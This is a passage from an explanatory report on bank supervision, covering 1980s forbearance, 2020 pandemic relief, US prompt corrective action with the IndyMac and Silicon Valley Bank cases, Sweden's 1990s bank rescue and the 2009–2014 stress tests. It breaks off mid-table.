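Supervisors promised not to take enforcement action against a farm or energy bank for having too little capital, as long as its capital was at least 4 percent of assets and its weakness came from the economy rather than bad management. The bank had to submit a plan to restore its capital within seven years and report its progress annually. The programme did not add capital on paper, so a participating bank still showed a ratio below the minimum.

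Only 52 banks had joined the programme by the end of 1986, and legislators complained that it was too hard to enter. In mid-1987 the supervisors dropped the 4 percent floor, admitted any bank whose problems were beyond its managers' control, and extended the programme by two years. Congress still passed its own scheme for spreading farm losses, but only 33 more banks used it.

The supervisors' programme admitted 301 banks, with assets of about $13 billion. One year after leaving it, 201 were operating independently, 35 had merged without FDIC money and 65 had failed, according to the FDIC's *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s*. Among banks with assets below $100 million, failures in the programme cost 21 percent of assets, compared with 22 percent at similar banks outside it. Delay doesn't seem to have added much to the losses. But if supervisors selected the better-managed banks,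 the failures among them should have cost less than average, so these banks may have deteriorated somewhat during the delay.

The FDIC also estimated that 12 of the 22 surviving savings banks and 50 of the 236 surviving farm and energy banks might have closed under the stricter law Congress passed in 1991. Most of the farm and energy banks were probably never weak enough for long enough to face closure under that law, so leniency only spared them milder penalties.

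Edward Kane objected that bank survival was the wrong test of the programmes. In his view, the government was supplying weak banks with capital and charging no dividend for it, so the programmes succeeded only if society earned enough on that capital to justify giving it away. The FDIC's figures on survival and losses do not measure that return.

### The pandemic relief of 2020

In the spring of 2020, lockdowns left many reliable borrowers without income. Congress let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause their payments. It also let banks ease the terms of other loans without reporting them as troubled, provided the borrower had been no more than 30 days late at the end of 2019. This condition excluded borrowers who were in difficulty before the pandemic. The reporting relief and the option to postpone the new loan-loss standard were due to end by December 2020, but Congress extended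 both to the start of 2022.

Bank supervisors also relaxed a capital rule. The supplementary leverage ratio compares a large bank's capital with all its assets, however safe they are. On 1 April the Federal Reserve (2020) excluded US government bonds and deposits at the central bank from the calculation for bank holding companies until 31 March 2021. It wanted to ease strains in the government bond market and encourage lending.

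Suppose a bank has capital of 50 and assets of 1,000, including 150 of government bonds and central bank deposits. Its ratio of capital to assets is 5 percent. If worried customers deposit another 100 and the bank leaves the money at the central bank, the ratio falls to 4.5 percent, although the bank has taken on almost no risk. With the exclusion, government bonds and central bank deposits don't count as assets, so the ratio is 5.9 percent both before and after the new deposits. The exclusion more than offset the inflow, because the bank could add 150 of riskier assets and still report 5 percent. In May supervisors extended the exclusion to the holding companies' banks, but a bank that used it needed permission to pay dividends.

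Both exclusions ended on the planned date (Federal Reserve, 2021; *Temporary supplementary leverage ratio changes to expire as scheduled*, 2021). The Federal Reserve also said it would consult on changing the ratio itself, so the return to the old rule did not settle whether the rule was a good one.

Only four insured American banks failed in 2020 and none in 2021. But the government had lent small businesses about $800 billion, most of which it later forgave, and had sent money to households. When a restaurant used this aid to pay its bank, taxpayers covered a loss the bank might otherwise have taken. The banks' low losses are therefore weak evidence of what forbearance would have cost without public aid. While loan reporting was relaxed, outsiders also had trouble telling borrowers who would recover from those who were paying only because of the aid.

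### Models in which leniency is best

Kocherlakota and Shim (2005), in *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, analyse a bank whose borrowers have good projects but repay mainly to avoid losing their collateral, such as land. If land prices collapse, borrowers can stop repaying and keep the projects. The bank then can't repay its depositors, but closing it would stop projects that are still worth finishing.

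A simplified version shows when taxpayers should accept this. Suppose a project turns 100 of deposits into 125. If the collateral keeps its value, the bank can collect the 125, repay depositors and pay up to 25 for deposit insurance. If the collateral collapses, the bank collects nothing and taxpayers pay the depositors 100. Stopping the project would recover the 100 but give up the extra 25.

When the chance of a collapse is 10 percent, taxpayers can collect an average of 22.5 in premiums and expect to pay out 10, so they can afford to let every project continue. At 30 percent, they could collect 17.5 and would expect to pay out 30, so they would agree to insure deposits only if the regulator stopped some projects. They would break even at 20 percent. So the best policy after a collapse depends both on how likely the collapse seemed beforehand and on how bad things are now.

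This result holds only if the projects are good, the insurer can charge enough in normal years, and nobody takes more risk because they expect leniency. Kocherlakota and Shim acknowledge leaving out that extra risk-taking. In an earlier model by Shim, which includes hidden behaviour by bankers but no collateral shocks, prompt intervention is always the best policy, though sometimes this means only a partial closure or one that leaves some chance of a bailout.

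Investors seem to have considered a debt crisis unlikely in 1981, when six of the eight largest American banks still had the top credit rating. But much of the new lending to developing countries went toward interest on old loans or consumption, so it poorly fits the assumption that loans funded good projects. The savings banks fit that assumption better, because most of their borrowers were still making their payments. Kocherlakota and Shim suggest that forbearance may also have been the best policy in Japan, but this is doubtful given the evidence that Japanese banks kept lending to their least profitable customers.

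Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, give a different reason for leniency. In their model, uninsured depositors rely on the supervisor to screen out bad banks. When the supervisor closes one, they learn that its screening is worse than they thought and may withdraw money from other banks it supervises. They withdraw more readily than is best for society because they receive only part of the value a bank creates. A supervisor may therefore do best to keep a weak bank open without revealing that it is weak.

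Secret forbearance works only for a supervisor with a middling reputation. One with a strong reputation can close a bank without starting a panic, and one with a very weak reputation oversees banks that are not worth saving. People who expect secrecy are also less willing to deposit money. The model assumes that the supervisor wants what is best for society, which outsiders cannot easily verify when it acts in secret.

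Morrison and White illustrate the argument with three British banks. Northern Rock suffered a run after the Bank of England announced emergency support in 2007, while HBOS and RBS later received secret loans and suffered no run. Three banks at different stages of a crisis are thin evidence. The argument also applies poorly to the savings banks, because insurance covered almost all their deposits. It applies better to the large international banks, but they kept their funding even though their exposure to developing countries was widely known.

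Strict supervisors can cause runs in another way. Schilling (2018), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, shows that if a regulator steps in after fewer withdrawals, depositors run more often to get out first.

### Conditions that separate these cases from the failures

The savings banks, the farm banks and the borrowers of 2020 all suffered an outside shock that later eased. That seems to help a great deal, but the thrifts also got relief when interest rates fell, and many of them still collapsed. The large banks survived even though their developing-country loans never fully recovered, because they had time to build up capital. Supervisors also can't be sure in advance that a shock will pass. Japanese officials, for example, waited for land prices to stop falling, but the decline continued.

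The evidence for restraining growth and risk is stronger, because savings banks and thrifts faced the same interest rates in the same years with similar paper capital. The comparison is still imperfect because the FDIC chose 29 banks and could supervise each closely, while the Bank Board had hundreds of insolvent thrifts, too few examiners and too little money in its insurance fund to close them.

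Fixed end dates have a mixed record. The leverage-ratio exclusion ended on time, but lawmakers or supervisors extended the certificates, the farm programme and the 2020 relief on loan reporting. The large banks had no deadline, and their forbearance ended when Citicorp decided to recognise its losses. A deadline is probably easiest to keep when the emergency ends first.

Public disclosure is the condition these cases support least. The large banks recovered while reporting doubtful loans at full value, and no comparison isolates the effect of disclosure at the other banks. The best reason for disclosure is that it lets outsiders see how far a bank is below the standard and whether it is recovering. In the farm programme, each bank's capital ratio still showed the shortfall, whereas a savings bank's certificates raised its reported capital without adding any cash.

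## Prompt corrective action: fixed triggers in American law since 1991

By 1991 the thrift losses had discredited forbearance in Congress. According to the FDIC history, legislators who had urged leniency in the 1980s were no longer willing to let supervisors keep weak banks open at their own discretion. In December 1991 Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which put new money into the insurance fund for commercial banks and introduced prompt corrective action. As a bank's capital ratios fall, supervisors must take a fixed series of steps, ending in closure.

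### The five categories

Supervisors place every insured bank in one of five categories, using two kinds of capital ratio. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. Risk-based ratios divide capital by assets weighted by risk, so a government bond counts for little or nothing and an ordinary business loan counts in full. Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money, and total capital adds items such as loan-loss reserves and some long-term debt. A bank that misses the threshold for any one ratio drops to the lower category. The table shows the main thresholds since 2015.

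| Category | Leverage ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Total risk-based ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 8% or more | 10% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 6% or more | 8% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 4% | below 6% | below 8% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 3% | below 4% | below 6% |
| Critically undercapitalised | tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | any | any |

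GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that the thresholds had not changed since 1992. In 2015 supervisors raised the Tier 1 thresholds by 1 or 2 percentage points and added a test, not shown in the table, for common shareholders' equity. The only number fixed by the statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, is a minimum of 2 percent of assets for the critical level. Supervisors set the other thresholds by regulation and can change them the same way. The critical level is measured in tangible equity, which excludes goodwill, the source of most of the thrifts' reported capital in 1983.

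### One bank's decline

Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million and capital of $60 million when its borrowers begin to default. If we ignore the risk-based ratios, its leverage ratio of 6 percent puts it in the top category. A loss of $15 million cuts the ratio to 4.6 percent, and the bank drops to the "adequately capitalised" category. It then needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which brokers collect from savers across the country and place at banks that offer good rates.

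Another $10 million of losses brings the ratio to 3.6 percent, which makes the bank undercapitalised. It can't pay dividends, and it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. The supervisor may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic and it would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any parent company must guarantee the plan for up to 5 percent of the bank's assets, or about $49 million. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank can't grow, and it generally can't open branches or enter new businesses. The Bank Board placed no such limits on insolvent thrifts in the early 1980s.

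After a further $10 million of losses, the ratio is 2.6 percent and the bank is significantly undercapitalised. The supervisor must take at least one action from a list that includes making the bank shrink, stop risky activities or dismiss its managers. It must order the bank to sell shares or merge, cap the interest the bank pays on deposits, and restrict its dealings with affiliated companies, unless it determines that a particular measure would not help. Senior executives can't receive bonuses or raises without the supervisor's approval. The same rules apply to an undercapitalised bank that fails to produce an acceptable plan.

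A final loss of $8 million leaves capital of $17 million, or 1.8 percent of assets. The bank is now critically undercapitalised and needs the FDIC's consent for any major transaction or material change in its accounting methods. The supervisor must put the bank into receivership within 90 days, which means the FDIC takes it over to sell it or wind it up. The supervisor can choose an alternative only if it documents why the alternative is better and the FDIC agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the supervisor renews it.

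Renewals also have a limit. The supervisor must close the bank if its capital still averages below the critical level during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell that low. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent, following its plan, profitable or becoming so, and reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they do not expect it to fail. A bank can therefore stay critically undercapitalised for about a year before closure becomes almost unavoidable.

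Supervisors can also act before the ratios require it. After a hearing, they can treat a bank in an unsafe condition as if it were one category lower, but they cannot use this power to place it in the critical category.

### The least-cost rule and the review after failure

When a bank fails, the act requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs the insurance fund least. Suppose a failed bank has $85 million of insured deposits, $15 million of uninsured deposits and assets that will sell for $80 million. If the FDIC pays off the insured depositors and sells the assets, it recovers 85 percent of the proceeds, or $68 million, and loses $17 million. The uninsured depositors lose $3 million.

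Suppose another bank offers to take over all the deposits and assets if the FDIC pays it $16 million. It asks for less than the $20 million shortfall because it values the customers. The FDIC has to accept, and the uninsured depositors lose nothing. If the buyer wants $19 million, the FDIC has to refuse, even if paying off only the insured depositors might frighten customers at other banks.

Congress left an exception for cases in which following the rule would seriously damage the economy or financial stability. Using it requires the support of two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, and the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president. The banking industry then pays the extra cost through a special levy. Officials will want to depart from the rule in a crisis, and the exception allows this, but no supervisor can use it alone.

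If a bank failure costs the fund a large sum, the supervisor's inspector general must report within six months on why the bank failed and how the supervisor used its powers. The agency must release the report to anyone who asks, with few deletions. Congress originally required a review when the loss exceeded $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets, whichever was greater. In July 2010, during the worst year for failures since the thrift crisis, Congress relaxed the requirement by raising the threshold to $200 million. But the same law scheduled a cut to $50 million from 2014 and required briefer reports on smaller losses.

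### How the triggers performed

Prompt corrective action faced little strain in its first 15 years. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and FDIC officials told GAO that banks often held capital above the thresholds to avoid mandatory action. But the economy was also growing strongly, and supervisors had introduced other capital requirements at about the same time, so the act may explain only part of the improvement.

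The financial crisis was the first severe test of prompt corrective action. GAO counted 569 banks that fell below the "adequately capitalised" line between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the FDIC, and only 30 had recovered enough to be off the problem list.

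All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. At the 25 banks that failed without first crossing a trigger, the median loss was 29.1 percent. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at the banks that had crossed a trigger, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is disappointing, but the comparison does not measure the act's whole effect, because banks in both groups operated under the act and may have held more capital as a result.

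A bank closed with capital of 2 percent of assets should cost the insurer nothing if its assets are worth what its accounts show. A loss of nearly 28 percent means the insurer recovered about 70 cents for each dollar of recorded assets. Part of the gap comes from the expense and disruption of a failure, but much of it probably reflects losses the bank had not yet recorded.

The central weakness of prompt corrective action is that it relies on book capital, which falls only after trouble has begun. Borrowers miss payments before the bank writes down the loans and reports less capital. At the end of 2007, loans in trouble and repossessed property already made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at healthy ones. Many banks then deteriorated too quickly for the early steps to help. Nearly half of those that crossed a trigger and failed had been undercapitalised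 for no more than two quarters, and 40 percent skipped the first trigger and entered the scheme in one of the two lowest categories.

Supervisors had usually noticed the problems before a bank failed. GAO found that 82.5 percent of the 252 failed banks it examined had been on a supervisor's watch list, typically for almost two years. But supervisors often did little in response. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action outside the trigger scheme until the last 180 days before failure. For later failures, that share fell to about 22 percent.

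GAO recommended considering additional triggers, such as bad loans or heavy concentration in one kind of lending, and supervisors generally agreed. But an earlier trigger would also catch more banks that would have recovered, and forcing them to shrink does some harm. Supervisors credited the existing scheme with helping state officials close banks despite heavy pressure for leniency. They also thought the 90-day deadline raised bids, because it gave possible buyers time to inspect a bank.

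### The cost of closing late

Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated what these delays cost at 433 commercial banks closed between 2007 and 2014. They kept the 2 percent closure line but measured capital after a standard write-down of bad loans. For example, a bank might report capital of 40 and loan-loss reserves of 10 on assets of 1,000, with 80 of loans in default. A standard write-down of 40 percent would create a loss of 32, with reserves covering 10 and capital the other 22. That would leave capital of 18, or about 1.8 percent of assets, so the supervisor would have to act even though the bank still reported 4 percent.

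On this measure, the banks crossed the 2 percent line an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed, according to *Close failing banks before they cost US billions of dollars, says study* (2017), a university summary of the research. Cole and White estimate that the delay cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the closures cost the FDIC. The estimate covers only banks that closed, and some others would have crossed the stricter line and recovered.

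*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) offers stronger evidence that strictness itself reduces losses. At some American banks, federal and state examiners take turns leading examinations, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. Which of them led a bank's examination early in the financial crisis was largely a matter of chance, and it influenced how strictly supervisors treated the bank for the rest of the crisis.

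Banks that drew stricter examiners recognised more losses and reported less capital. Supervisors closed the failing ones about a year sooner, and the FDIC's losses on them were lower by about 9 percent of assets, compared with an average loss of 23 percent. Stricter supervision also roughly doubled the chance of failure, raising it by 3.2 percentage points, and reduced lending. Some of the lost loans would have gone to hopeless borrowers, but strictness probably hurt some sound borrowers too, because business loans, which had lower default rates, also fell.

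Correia and colleagues also found that revisions to a bank's accounts after examinations can explain up to half of the fall in its capital ratio in the five years before failure. Examiners therefore help determine the ratio on which the fixed triggers depend, so a lenient examiner can delay closure without waiving a trigger.

### IndyMac: backdated capital

IndyMac, a mortgage lender in California, grew from nearly $5 billion in assets in 2000 to more than $30 billion in early 2008. It often lent without verifying borrowers' incomes, then sold most of the loans to investors. When those investors stopped buying in late 2007, it was left with $10.7 billion of loans it could not sell. It came to rely on brokered deposits, which rose from about $1.5 billion to $6.9 billion between August 2007 and March 2008.

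IndyMac's supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, the Treasury agency that had replaced the Bank Board. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) found that the agency assigned as many as 40 examiners to IndyMac at times but took no enforcement action until June 2008. IndyMac was still not on the agency's list of problem thrifts that month.

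At the end of March 2008, IndyMac was close to falling out of the top capital category, which would have meant needing the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits. On 9 May its parent company put in $50 million. The western regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, IndyMac's regulator, let it count $18 million of this as if it had arrived by 31 March, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. That was only about 0.06 percent of IndyMac's assets, but it kept the thrift in the top category.

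The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) found that five thrifts besides IndyMac had backdated capital. The senior deputy director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had ordered one of them to do it. In another case, OTS objected beforehand but let the entry stand when the thrift ignored the objection. OTS made only one of the six thrifts correct its accounts. Its director later conceded that IndyMac's entry was wrong, because the thrift had recorded no promise of the money from its parent before the quarter ended.

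The agency closed IndyMac on 11 July 2008, after a run, and the FDIC expected the failure to cost $10.7 billion. ProPublica put the cost of the extra months at tens of millions of dollars for the FDIC and uninsured depositors, so backdating the payment caused only a small part of the loss. But it let the agency avoid the trigger that would have had the FDIC decide whether IndyMac could go on taking brokered deposits. The FDIC had more reason to be strict because it would have to pay for a failure.

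The statutory review that followed IndyMac's failure helped bring the backdating to light. During the review, the FDIC's inspector general passed on an auditor's note of a telephone call in which the regional director had discussed the backdating. That director and the senior deputy director were placed on leave, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the agency.

### Silicon Valley Bank: losses outside the ratio

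Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, was in the top capital category when it failed in March 2023, without any falsified dates. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Because it had classified most of them as "held to maturity", it could keep them on its books at cost. A post on Notice & Comment, a regulation blog, describes the bank as a bond fund attached to a smaller loan book and compares it to the thrifts.

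At the end of 2022, bonds that the bank carried at about $91 billion were worth about $76 billion. The unrecorded loss was $15 billion, and the bank's parent company had about $16 billion in equity. Leaving tax aside, deducting the loss would have reduced capital to roughly half a percent of assets, far below the critical level. Reported capital stayed high, so no trigger required supervisors to act.

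The bonds were mostly safe, and the bank would have recovered its money if it could have held them to maturity. Other banks with similar losses survived because their depositors stayed. But most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March. Supervisors closed the bank the next morning. A scheme with deadlines of 45 and 90 days can do little about a run that fast unless it forces the bank to raise capital long before the run begins.

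Supervisors had noticed weaknesses at this bank too. It had 31 open warnings from the Federal Reserve when it failed, according to Central Banking's *Have regulators gone soft on enforcement?*, and the number had been rising for at least four years. GAO found that supervisors failed to escalate their concerns about this bank and Signature Bank, which collapsed shortly afterwards (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The government then used the systemic-risk exception to protect all depositors at both banks, including the uninsured.

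### Looser supervision in 2025 and 2026

The triggers remain in the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section, but supervisors have relaxed much of the oversight around them. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve revised its supervisory principles, telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation". It also revived "observations", which banks are free to ignore, as an alternative to formal warnings. Central Banking reports that the Fed issued nearly 1,000 warnings in 2024 and fewer than half as many in 2025.

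At the end of 2024 the Federal Reserve rated 63 percent of large banks "not well managed". A year later about two-thirds were rated "well managed". That share rose to 81 percent after the Federal Reserve changed the rating system in January 2026, though the increase may reflect the new method more than better management.

These changes differ from the forbearance of the 1980s because no wave of failing banks prompted them. The Federal Reserve also has an argument against the old method, since 31 warnings did not save Silicon Valley Bank. But most large banks were falling short under the old ratings, and the changes are mostly lenient. The Federal Reserve is also considering raising the asset thresholds above which stricter rules apply, although its own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure criticised the lighter rules for banks of that size.

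Capital rules are loosening as well. In November 2025 supervisors lowered the supplementary leverage requirement for the largest banks, the rule they had temporarily relaxed in 2020. Maya's *Easing capital rules will require banks to rediscover self-discipline* describes a revised proposal for applying the international Basel III standards that would lower capital requirements for both the largest banks and smaller ones. Such changes can affect the triggers without altering their percentages. If a bank has capital of 40 and its loans count as 500 after risk weighting, its ratio is 8 percent. If a new rule counts the same loans as 450, the ratio rises to 8.9 percent, and the bank can lose more before it falls below a trigger.

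Fixed triggers constrain supervisors once a bank reports that it has lost its capital, but they do much less to make the bank report the loss. The evidence from Correia and colleagues suggests that if examiners demand fewer write-downs, banks will cross the triggers later and cost the insurer more. The new principles need not have that effect, because unrecorded loan losses are a material risk of the kind examiners are supposed to pursue. It is uncertain whether examiners will pursue them when many banks are in trouble, since the new approach has not yet been through a banking crisis.

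## Outside checks on bank losses: Sweden, stress tests and euro-area supervision

Banks have a reason to delay writing down bad loans, and so do supervisors who would have to explain why nobody noticed sooner. Some governments have therefore had the loans valued by people with no past decisions to defend. Sweden set up a new authority to do this during its banking crisis of the early 1990s. The European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed the euro area's largest banks in 2014, just before it took over their supervision. The same reasoning is part of the case for outside evaluators at AI companies.

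The United States did not go as far in 2009. Its usual supervisors ran the stress test, which estimated each bank's losses and capital in a bad scenario. But they tested all the largest banks together, using the same assumptions, and published the results.

### Sweden's guarantee

Sweden lifted its limits on bank lending in 1985, and banks with little experience of judging risk competed to lend against property. Property prices later fell by more than half in 18 months. According to Andersson and Viotti's *Managing and preventing financial crises*, the seven largest banks, which had about 90 percent of the market, lost the equivalent of 12 percent of annual national output on their loans, and six of them needed more capital.

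Sweden had no deposit insurance and no special law for taking over a failing bank. At first the Finance Ministry dealt with one bank at a time. Stefan Ingves, who later ran the new authority, recalled in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2022) that the ministry had to put capital into some savings banks three times, and that "we were clueless" the first time.

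In September 1992 Sweden's Gota Bank became insolvent, and foreign lenders were losing confidence in the country's other banks during a currency crisis. On 24 September the centre-right government and the Social Democratic opposition jointly announced that the state would protect the banks' creditors. According to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *Blanket Guarantee Programs*, the guarantee excluded only shareholders and holders of perpetual subordinated loans, and the banks paid no fee for it.

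Ingves says the government chose not to make the guarantee legally binding. It promised that the banks would be able to pay, without saying how, so no creditor could present a claim to the state. This left the government free to put in capital, which costs much less than taking on a bank's debts. If a bank has assets of 95 and owes 100, for example, 13 of new money gives it capital of 8.

Jonung (2009), in *The Swedish model for resolving the banking crisis of 1991-93*, puts political unity first among his reasons for the policy's success. He was the prime minister's chief economic adviser from 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but his explanation is plausible. The Social Democrats had deregulated lending and the centre-right government had inherited the results, so both sides knew that earlier policies had helped cause the crisis. The opposition also had a seat in the new authority and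 could see what it was doing. Parliament set no limit on the money available, because Finland's parliament had set one and then had to raise it, which was very damaging politically.

### Valuing every bank the same way

In *The Swedish Experience*, Bäckström, who was at the Finance Ministry at the time, describes two strategies open to the Bank Support Authority. It could let banks delay reporting losses for as long as the law allowed and write them down gradually out of income. That would avoid forced sales at low prices, but the losses would grow if the trouble lasted, as they had at American savings and loans. Or it could disclose all expected losses at the start and risk exaggerating them, because property would be valued in a depressed market. Sweden chose early disclosure, while Japanese officials in the same years were waiting for land prices to recover.

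Banks that wanted support had to open their accounts to inspection. Ingves says the supervisor and the central bank took no part in the work, because they did not know how to run or restructure a bank and because a supervisor has already failed by the time a crisis begins. Jonung, however, describes closer cooperation between the agencies. The authority relied heavily on foreign consultants and investment bankers, and divided the tasks among them so that no firm gained too much influence.

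Most of the bad loans were tied to commercial property, so a board of experts set the yields that the authority used to value each type of building. An office that earns rent of 8 a year is worth 100 at a yield of 8 percent, but only 80 at 10 percent. If banks could choose their own yields, one bank might report a loan of 90 on that office as fully covered while another reported a loss of 10 on an identical loan.

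A computer model then projected each bank's capital over the next three to five years, and the authority sorted the banks into groups.

| Group | Projected capital | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Falls, but stays above the 8% minimum | Owners supply any new capital | SE-Banken |
| B | Drops below 8% for a time, then recovers | Owners supply capital and the state guarantees more if needed | Föreningsbanken |
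| C | Falls to zero or below | Closure or merger, whichever costs society less | Gota Bank |

American supervisors had lowered capital requirements for thrifts whose shortfalls they hoped were temporary. Sweden kept its minimum and promised to supply the missing capital itself. It agreed to buy new shares in Föreningsbanken if the bank's capital ratio fell below 9 percent, but the ratio never fell that low.

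Banks reported their losses at different speeds despite common valuation. By the end of 1993, Nordbanken and Gota, both state-owned, had reported 94 percent of their 1991–1996 loan losses. SE-Banken, which was anxious to avoid state ownership, had reported 65 percent of its own. Its borrowers may have defaulted later, but its owners also had more to lose from reporting losses early.

### Shareholders and the bad-asset company

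The authority aimed to save banks without protecting their owners, so if the state put capital into a bank, the existing shareholders were to lose an equivalent amount. Ingves told banks that disliked these terms to raise capital on the stock market, and several did. Bank groups raised 13 billion kronor from investors, while over 98 percent of the 65 billion kronor in state support went to Nordbanken and Gota, according to the New Bagehot Project.

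The government had been more generous to shareholders before the general guarantee. In 1992 it paid about 2 billion kronor to buy out Nordbanken's private shareholders. Gota's shareholders later demanded compensation, arguing that their bank still had a positive value, but a court agreed with the government that the bank was insolvent. Parliament then let the authority take over any bank whose capital ratio fell below 2 percent, so that it would not have to argue again over whether a bank still had value.

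The state moved Nordbanken's worst loans into a separate company, Securum, which paid 50 billion kronor for loans with a face value of 67 billion. Securum received 24 billion kronor of capital, enough to hold assets for up to 15 years. It may have paid too much for the loans, which would have been a hidden subsidy to Nordbanken, but the state owned both companies, so no private owner gained.

Securum did the opposite of zombie lending. About 70 percent of the companies that owed it money went bankrupt, and it took over some 2,500 properties and many businesses. By holding these back, it avoided a flood of sales in 1993, when few buyers had money. It sold most of them from 1995 on and closed in 1997. VoxEU's *Resolving banking crisis* reports that the bad-asset companies returned less than half of their original capital to the treasury, measured in real dollars.

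### What the rescue cost, and how much exports helped

Bäckström puts the state's initial outlay at just over 4 percent of a year's national output, and Jonung puts it at 3.6 percent. Estimates of the final cost vary more. The New Bagehot Project cites estimates from 1.5 percent of output in 1991 to 2.1 percent in 1997, whereas Jonung thinks the state had roughly recovered its money about 15 years after the crisis. The final cost depends on the end date used, because the state kept shares in Nordbanken until 2013, and on how much interest is counted on the state's money until it was recovered. All these figures are small compared with the damage to the economy. Output fell by about 6 percent between 1990 and 1993, and unemployment rose from 3 to 12 percent.

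Besides candid valuation, a weaker currency also helped Sweden. The country gave up its fixed exchange rate in November 1992, and the krona lost much of its value. Exports grew by 8 percent in 1993 and 13 percent in 1994, interest rates fell, and borrowers found it easier to pay. Jonung calls the depreciation the main driver of the recovery. The economy improved while the authority's experts were still working through the loans, and the remaining banks could then raise capital privately, so nobody learned how well the authority could tell a viable bank from a hopeless one.

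The guarantee and the central bank's foreign-currency loans probably kept the banks funded in the two months before the krona fell. Exports do not explain how the banks got through those months. The case for Sweden's valuation policy is weaker because the recovery began so soon after it.

### The American stress test of 2009

In February 2009 American supervisors began testing the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. More than 150 examiners, economists and accountants from three agencies took part, according to Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Each firm estimated its losses for 2009 and 2010 in two scenarios, one that followed the usual forecasts and one with a deeper recession. Supervisors gave all the firms the same range of likely loss rates, checked the firms' estimates against independent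 benchmarks and then made their own.

The table shows two-year losses as a percentage of loans, from the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009).

| Type of loan | Range given to firms, expected recession | Range given to firms, deeper recession | Supervisors' final estimate, deeper recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 5–6 | 7–8.5 | 8.8 |
| Second mortgages | 9–12 | 12–16 | 13.8 |
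| Business loans | 3–4 | 5–8 | 6.1 |
| Commercial property | 5–7.5 | 9–12 | 8.5 |
| Credit cards | 12–17 | 18–20 | 22.5 |

The final estimate of losses across all loans was 9.1 percent, higher than American commercial banks' losses in the worst two years of the 1930s. Losses on securities and trading brought the total to about $600 billion.

Supervisors then asked how much capital each firm would need to finish 2010 with Tier 1 capital of 6 percent of risk-weighted assets, including common shareholders' equity of 4 percent. Nine firms already had enough, and the other ten were together short by $185 billion at the end of 2008. Asset sales, changes to their share structure and good early results had reduced the gap to $75 billion by the time the Federal Reserve published the results on 7 May.

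Almost the whole gap was in common equity, so a firm could close part of it by persuading preferred shareholders, who rank ahead of common shareholders, to swap their shares for common ones. A swap brings in no cash, but it makes the firm safer because the former preferred shareholders now share in losses from the start.

Supervisors normally keep examination results secret, but this time they published their method in April and then each firm's results by name, hoping to end the uncertainty about which firms were weak. The ten firms had a month to write a plan for raising capital and until early November to carry it out. The Treasury offered to buy preferred shares that would convert into common equity if needed, so a firm that could not find private investors could still raise capital.

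By November the ten firms had raised their common equity by more than $77 billion (Dallas Fed, 2009). GMAC, a car lender, was the only one that needed further money from the Treasury to cover its capital shortfall.

Some of the estimates look lenient for a test that the Federal Reserve described as deliberately stringent. The final loss estimate for commercial property was below the range that supervisors had given the firms for a deeper recession. The Federal Reserve judged its estimates to be near the middle of those by outside analysts, although many were hard to compare. The test also relied on the 19 firms having $363 billion of earnings and other resources to absorb losses. An overestimate of a fifth would have amounted to $73 billion, about as much as the firms had to raise. Officials had a reason to be lenient, because the Treasury already owned $216 billion of preferred shares in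 the 19 firms. Even so, the test made ten large firms strengthen their capital in public, which American supervisors had not done in the 1980s.

### Europe's tests of 2010, 2011 and 2014

European supervisors published their own test in July 2010. Seven of the 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but in November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. In the July 2011 test, eight of 90 banks failed, with a shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably and collapsed that October. The Spanish bank Bankia also passed, and the government had to nationalise it in May 2012.

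These tests began with the values in the banks' own accounts, and national supervisors did most of the checking. A harsh scenario is of little use if those values leave out losses that have already happened. The 2010 test also applied falls in government bond prices only to bonds that banks held for trading, although banks held most of their government bonds in other categories.

In the 2014 exercise, an asset quality review came before the stress test. Reviewers examined loan files and collateral values, and the stress test then started from the corrected figures. The table shows why this matters, using a bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and the 5.5 percent minimum capital ratio that banks had to meet in the adverse scenario.

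| | Starting from the bank's accounts | Starting from the reviewed values |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 80 | 65 |
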